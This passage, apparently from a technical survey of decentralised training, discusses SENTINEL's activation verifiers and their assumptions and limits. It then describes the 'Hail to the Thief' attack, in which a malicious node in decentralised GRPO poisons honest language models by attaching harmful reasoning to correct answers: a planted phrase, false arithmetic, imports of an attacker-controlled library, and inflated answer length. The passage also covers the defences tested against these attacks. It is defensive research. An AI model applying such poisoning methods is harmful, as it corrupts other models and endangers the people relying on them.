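Corrupting activations can do as much damage as corrupting gradients, although most Byzantine research has considered only gradients. The verifiers stopped the most destructive attacks but missed some weaker ones, including reversing the gradient. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that workers who stay below the detection threshold can shift the final result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. In a larger test, with four billion parameters and 176 workers, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without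 an attack.

SENTINEL depends on several conditions that an open network may not meet. The verifiers and the workers that hold the first and last layers must be honest, and the first 1,000 steps must involve only honest workers. Fewer than half of the workers at each stage may be malicious. Random assignment makes this likely if there are enough workers. For p stages of d workers each, the paper proves that all stages have an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious workers is at most

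dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

With 16 stages of 100 workers and ε = 0.01, the formula allows 492 malicious workers among 1,600, or about 31%. With only eight workers per stage, as in the main test, it gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. The researchers avoided this problem by fixing the number of malicious workers at each stage.

SENTINEL also assumes at first that malicious workers do not collude. Detection still worked when up to 60% of the malicious workers coordinated, but beyond that the verifiers accused many honest workers. Collusion is a realistic concern in an open network, where one person may be able to register many computers. The usual Byzantine model is therefore right to assume hostile, coordinated workers, but most analyses apply it only to parameter gradients. Computers that hold the same layers still average these gradients, and SENTINEL relies on rules such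 as Krum to protect that average.

### When the malicious message is text

Some systems do not exchange gradients. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a decentralised form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models. Several computers write answers to the same or different questions and share the answers as text. Each computer then scores all the answers and uses them to update its own copy of the model.

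GRPO compares answers to the same question by giving answer i an advantage of (rᵢ − μ)/s, where rᵢ is its score and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. Training makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a question has 12 answers, and only the three from a malicious computer are correct. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each malicious answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each honest one has −0.58.

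The malicious computer can therefore write a correct answer and add something harmful to the reasoning before it. The scoring checks only the format and the final answer, so the addition earns the same reward as the rest. In the experiments, one of four computers was malicious, and the other three trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tried four attacks:

- **An irrelevant phrase.** Within about 40 rounds, almost all of the honest models' answers to mathematics questions began with the phrase "All hail to the thief".
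- **False arithmetic.** The models learned that 2 + 2 = 5, with a success rate of about 90%.
- **Malicious code.** More than half of the honest models' programs imported a library that an attacker could control.
- **Longer answers.** The answers remained correct but more than doubled in length, which would make the model more expensive to run.

Lemma 1 does not describe this attack, because no single answer can gain unlimited weight and each honest computer calculates its own gradient. With 12 answers to a question, no advantage can exceed √11, or about 3.3. The attack is closer to data poisoning, since the honest computers compute correct gradients from harmful text. There are no submitted gradients here for a robust rule to aggregate. The attacker also has little need for omniscience, because correct solutions to the questions are enough, and many public data sets include them.

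The two defences also have to examine text. One checks how probable each answer is under the model that supposedly wrote it, which works best when all the computers run the same model. The other has a separate language model judge the answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen report that these defences stopped the first three attacks, in some cases completely. Neither stopped the fourth, because a needlessly long answer can still be correct. The only remedy they found was to limit answer length, and the right limit depends on the task.
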